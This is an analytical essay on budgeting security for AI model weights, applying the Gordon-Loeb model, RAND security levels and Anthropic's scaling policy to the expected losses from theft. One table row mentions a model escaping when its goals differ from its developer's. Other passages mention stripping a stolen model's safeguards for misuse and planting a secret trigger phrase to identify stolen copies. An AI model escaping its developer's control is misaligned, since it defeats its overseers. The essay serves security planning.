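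The company should keep spending until one more dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar. Early measures usually help more than later ones, so the company reaches this point well before its spending equals the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of formulas for how spending lowers the chance of a breach. In both, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

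The simplest formula they use is:

chance after spending = chance now ÷ (1 + spending ÷ a)

Here a is the amount of money that halves the chance of a breach. The best amount to spend is then:

best spending = a × (√(expected loss ÷ a) − 1)

This formula gives a lower limit, 25% of the expected loss. The table assumes a 10% chance of theft, and its last column also assumes that the first $10 million of extra security halves that chance. Both assumptions are only illustrations.

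| Loss if someone steals the weights | Expected loss | 37% ceiling | Best spending if $10 million halves the chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5.6 million | $560,000 | $206,000 | Nothing |
| $500 million | $50 million | $18 million | $12 million |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $184 million | $61 million |

The ceiling rises in proportion to the loss, but in this example optimal spending rises only about fivefold when the loss rises tenfold. A developer that estimates its loss at $500 million when the true figure is $5 billion therefore spends about a fifth of what it should, and one that estimates it at $5.6 million spends nothing extra.

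Maryland Smith Research (2026), a publication of the business school where Gordon and Loeb developed the model, still presents the 37% rule as a practical benchmark for executives' budgets. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) reports that mathematicians later extended the rule to many other formulas, while other researchers found cases where it fails.

One such case is a large fixed cost, which security against states may well involve. The proof assumes that a company already has some security and can add to it in small amounts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that protecting algorithmic insights from states may require isolated facilities shielded against signal leaks. If such a facility cost $10 million before it had any effect, the best total spending at a $500 million loss would be about $22 million, or 45% of the expected loss, and the developer would still come out about $5 million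 ahead. If the facility cost $100 million, it would not be worth building at a $500 million loss, but at a $5 billion loss it would leave the developer about $270 million ahead. For large projects like this, the choice of figure can determine whether the protection is worth buying at all.

Gordon and Loeb also found that, in their second family of formulas, very easily stolen information can be so expensive to protect that the best amount of extra spending is zero. This may apply to some algorithmic insights more than to weights, which are easier to contain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for a company protecting its weights much more strongly than its insights.

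### Why the cost of the model is the wrong loss

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the loss is what the breach costs the company, for example the present value of the profits it loses from current and future sales. The cost of making or replacing the weights is a poor substitute for this loss, because the developer still has them after the theft and doesn't need to pay for new ones. Avoided-cost awards in court are also a poor basis for a security budget, because they measure the thief's benefit rather than the developer's loss.

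Suppose a model earns its developer $200 million a month in profit. A thief takes a tenth of its sales for eight months, after which a free model would have taken them anyway. The developer loses $160 million in profit and spends another $40 million on investigations, lawyers and repairing its reputation, for a total loss of $200 million. At a 10% chance of theft, the expected loss is $20 million, and the 37% ceiling on security spending is about $7 million. If an intelligence agency takes the weights and never competes with the owner, the loss might be only the $40 million, and the ceiling about $1.5 million. These figures are the same whether the model cost $500 million or $5 billion to develop.

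The loss could exceed the development cost if a rival got to market first with a copy of an unreleased model, but Banerjee doubts that a thief could compete this way. He thinks the owner would release its best model in response and undercut the thief, because it has more chips and can run them more cheaply at scale. This seems right for most thieves, but less so for a large foreign AI company that already has many customers and data centres.

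The owner might also be able to prove that a rival's service runs on the stolen model. Banerjee suggests training the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, which the owner can then try on a suspicious service. A state that wanted to avoid a diplomatic dispute would then have a reason to use the stolen model only internally, which would also limit the owner's lost sales.

### Harm that no cost figure captures

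Banerjee lists several reasons an attacker might want weights. Few have much to do with what the owner spent.

| What the attacker might do | Banerjee's view | What mostly determines the value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sell public access | Unprofitable for a state without enough chips | The attacker's running costs |
| Learn how the owner does research | Little to learn from the weights alone | What the attacker already knows |
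| Remove the safeguards and misuse the model | Possible with further training | The harm that the model makes possible |
| Sell the weights to a state | Perhaps $100 million or more, but doubtful | The model's lead over free ones |
| Use an unreleased model | Decent value if it speeds up research | The size of the speed-up |
| Publish the weights on principle | Unlikely | The attacker's beliefs |
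| Escape, if the attacker is the model itself | Possible if the model's goals differ from its developer's | Not a financial choice |

An attacker who wants to publish the weights or use them for terrorism doesn't need to save money by stealing them. The break-even rule therefore works for commercial thieves but can badly underestimate the number of other attackers.

Misuse is the clearest example of a harm that the owner's accounts leave out. If somebody removes a stolen model's safeguards and uses it to help make a biological weapon, the victims suffer nearly all the harm. The harm depends on what the model can do that free models cannot. A model's abilities are only loosely related to the cost of its final training run, as GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 show.

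*Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension of Gordon and Loeb's model that adds harm to other people to the owner's own loss. If the owner would lose $200 million and other people $10 billion, a 10% chance of theft makes the expected loss $1.02 billion, and the 37% ceiling rises from about $7 million to about $375 million. The $10 billion is invented and isn't evidence of the real harm, but the example shows that even a rough allowance for misuse can matter more than the choice between final run cost and total development cost. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little.

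Gordon and Loeb say their model is not meant for catastrophic losses or national assets. It assumes that a company treats a 1% chance of losing $10 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $100 million. Most people would pay more to avoid a disaster, so the best amount to spend would be higher than the model suggests.

Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that speeds up research fivefold, which he thinks could make it dramatically easier for a lagging country to overtake the leader. A thief that would otherwise take two years to catch up could do so in about five months if research were the main thing holding it back. A country short of chips would also need more computing power. The benefit would depend on the thief's research programme, so the owner's training cost would not help to estimate it.

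The loss of a technological lead is the hardest harm to price. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, an opinion column, argues that Chinese developers could use distillation to get around American chip restrictions, benefit from billions of dollars of American research, and undercut American companies on price. Those billions measure what the leader spent, but a policymaker also needs to know how many months the follower gains and how it uses them. A six-month gain might have little effect on a chatbot market and a large one on a military project.

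### What developers do now

RAND matches its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5, rather than to the cost of the model. SL3 should stop most OC3 attacks and SL4 most OC4 attacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define SL5 more modestly, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra to explain why weights are an attractive target, but its security levels don't depend on those figures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave it to each organisation to weigh costs and benefits, and don't try to quantify the impact of particular thefts.

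A developer could combine the two approaches by using the break-even table to decide which attackers to expect. On purely financial grounds, and taking the budgets at face value, an alternative that costs $5.6 million would call for SL3, one that costs $500 million for SL4, and one that costs $5 billion for SL5. The cheaper attacks available to states and the non-financial motives are both reasons to choose a higher level.

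AI companies' safety frameworks mostly base safeguards on what a model can do. RAND described the 2023 frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI as matching a model's capabilities and risks to safety requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls this an "if-then" principle, meaning that if a model reaches a certain capability, the company should introduce stricter safeguards, including against theft of the weights.

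The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| What the model can do | Recommended security for the industry |
| --- | --- |
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
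| Replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons | Roughly RAND's SL4, depending on the most plausible attackers |
| Automate or dramatically speed up top-tier research | Roughly RAND's SL4, with protection even against users backed by leading states |

These thresholds do not mention what a model cost to train. A model meets the research threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs", meaning within a factor of five, but those are the costs of using the model. A note on weapons gives a programme with millions of dollars as an example of a well-resourced team, which describes the attacker's budget, much as RAND's classes do.

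A model can also meet the research threshold by doubling the rate of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing each year and get three times as much out of each unit, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain. A thief who got the same benefit from the stolen model would gain an extra year of progress for each year of use. That extra progress is a more useful measure of the danger than the price of the final run.

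Anthropic's policy also says in its recommendations that developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. A cost-based valuation would count such rivals as threats, because one that stole a model might save hundreds of millions of dollars. The policy is concerned with catastrophe, which a rival with good safeguards would be less likely to cause. The owner would still want to protect its profits from that rival.

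The recommendations are not promises. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic previously committed to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The company now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. Its own plan is to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections and to run ambitious research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers.

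Anthropic (2026) records that in May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard covers. RAND puts insiders in OC3 alongside criminal groups, so ASL-3 appears to fall short of SL3 in this respect. Sophisticated insiders are also among the attackers who can steal the weights most cheaply.

A capability threshold sets a minimum level of protection for a dangerous model, but it doesn't tell a developer how much to spend protecting a model that crosses no threshold. The main risk from theft of such a model is to the developer's own business, so the developer can estimate its loss from expected lost profits and judge who will attack from the cost of a thief's cheapest alternative to stealing the weights. For a model that does cross a threshold, these financial estimates can justify more protection than the policy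 requires, but a low training cost doesn't justify less.
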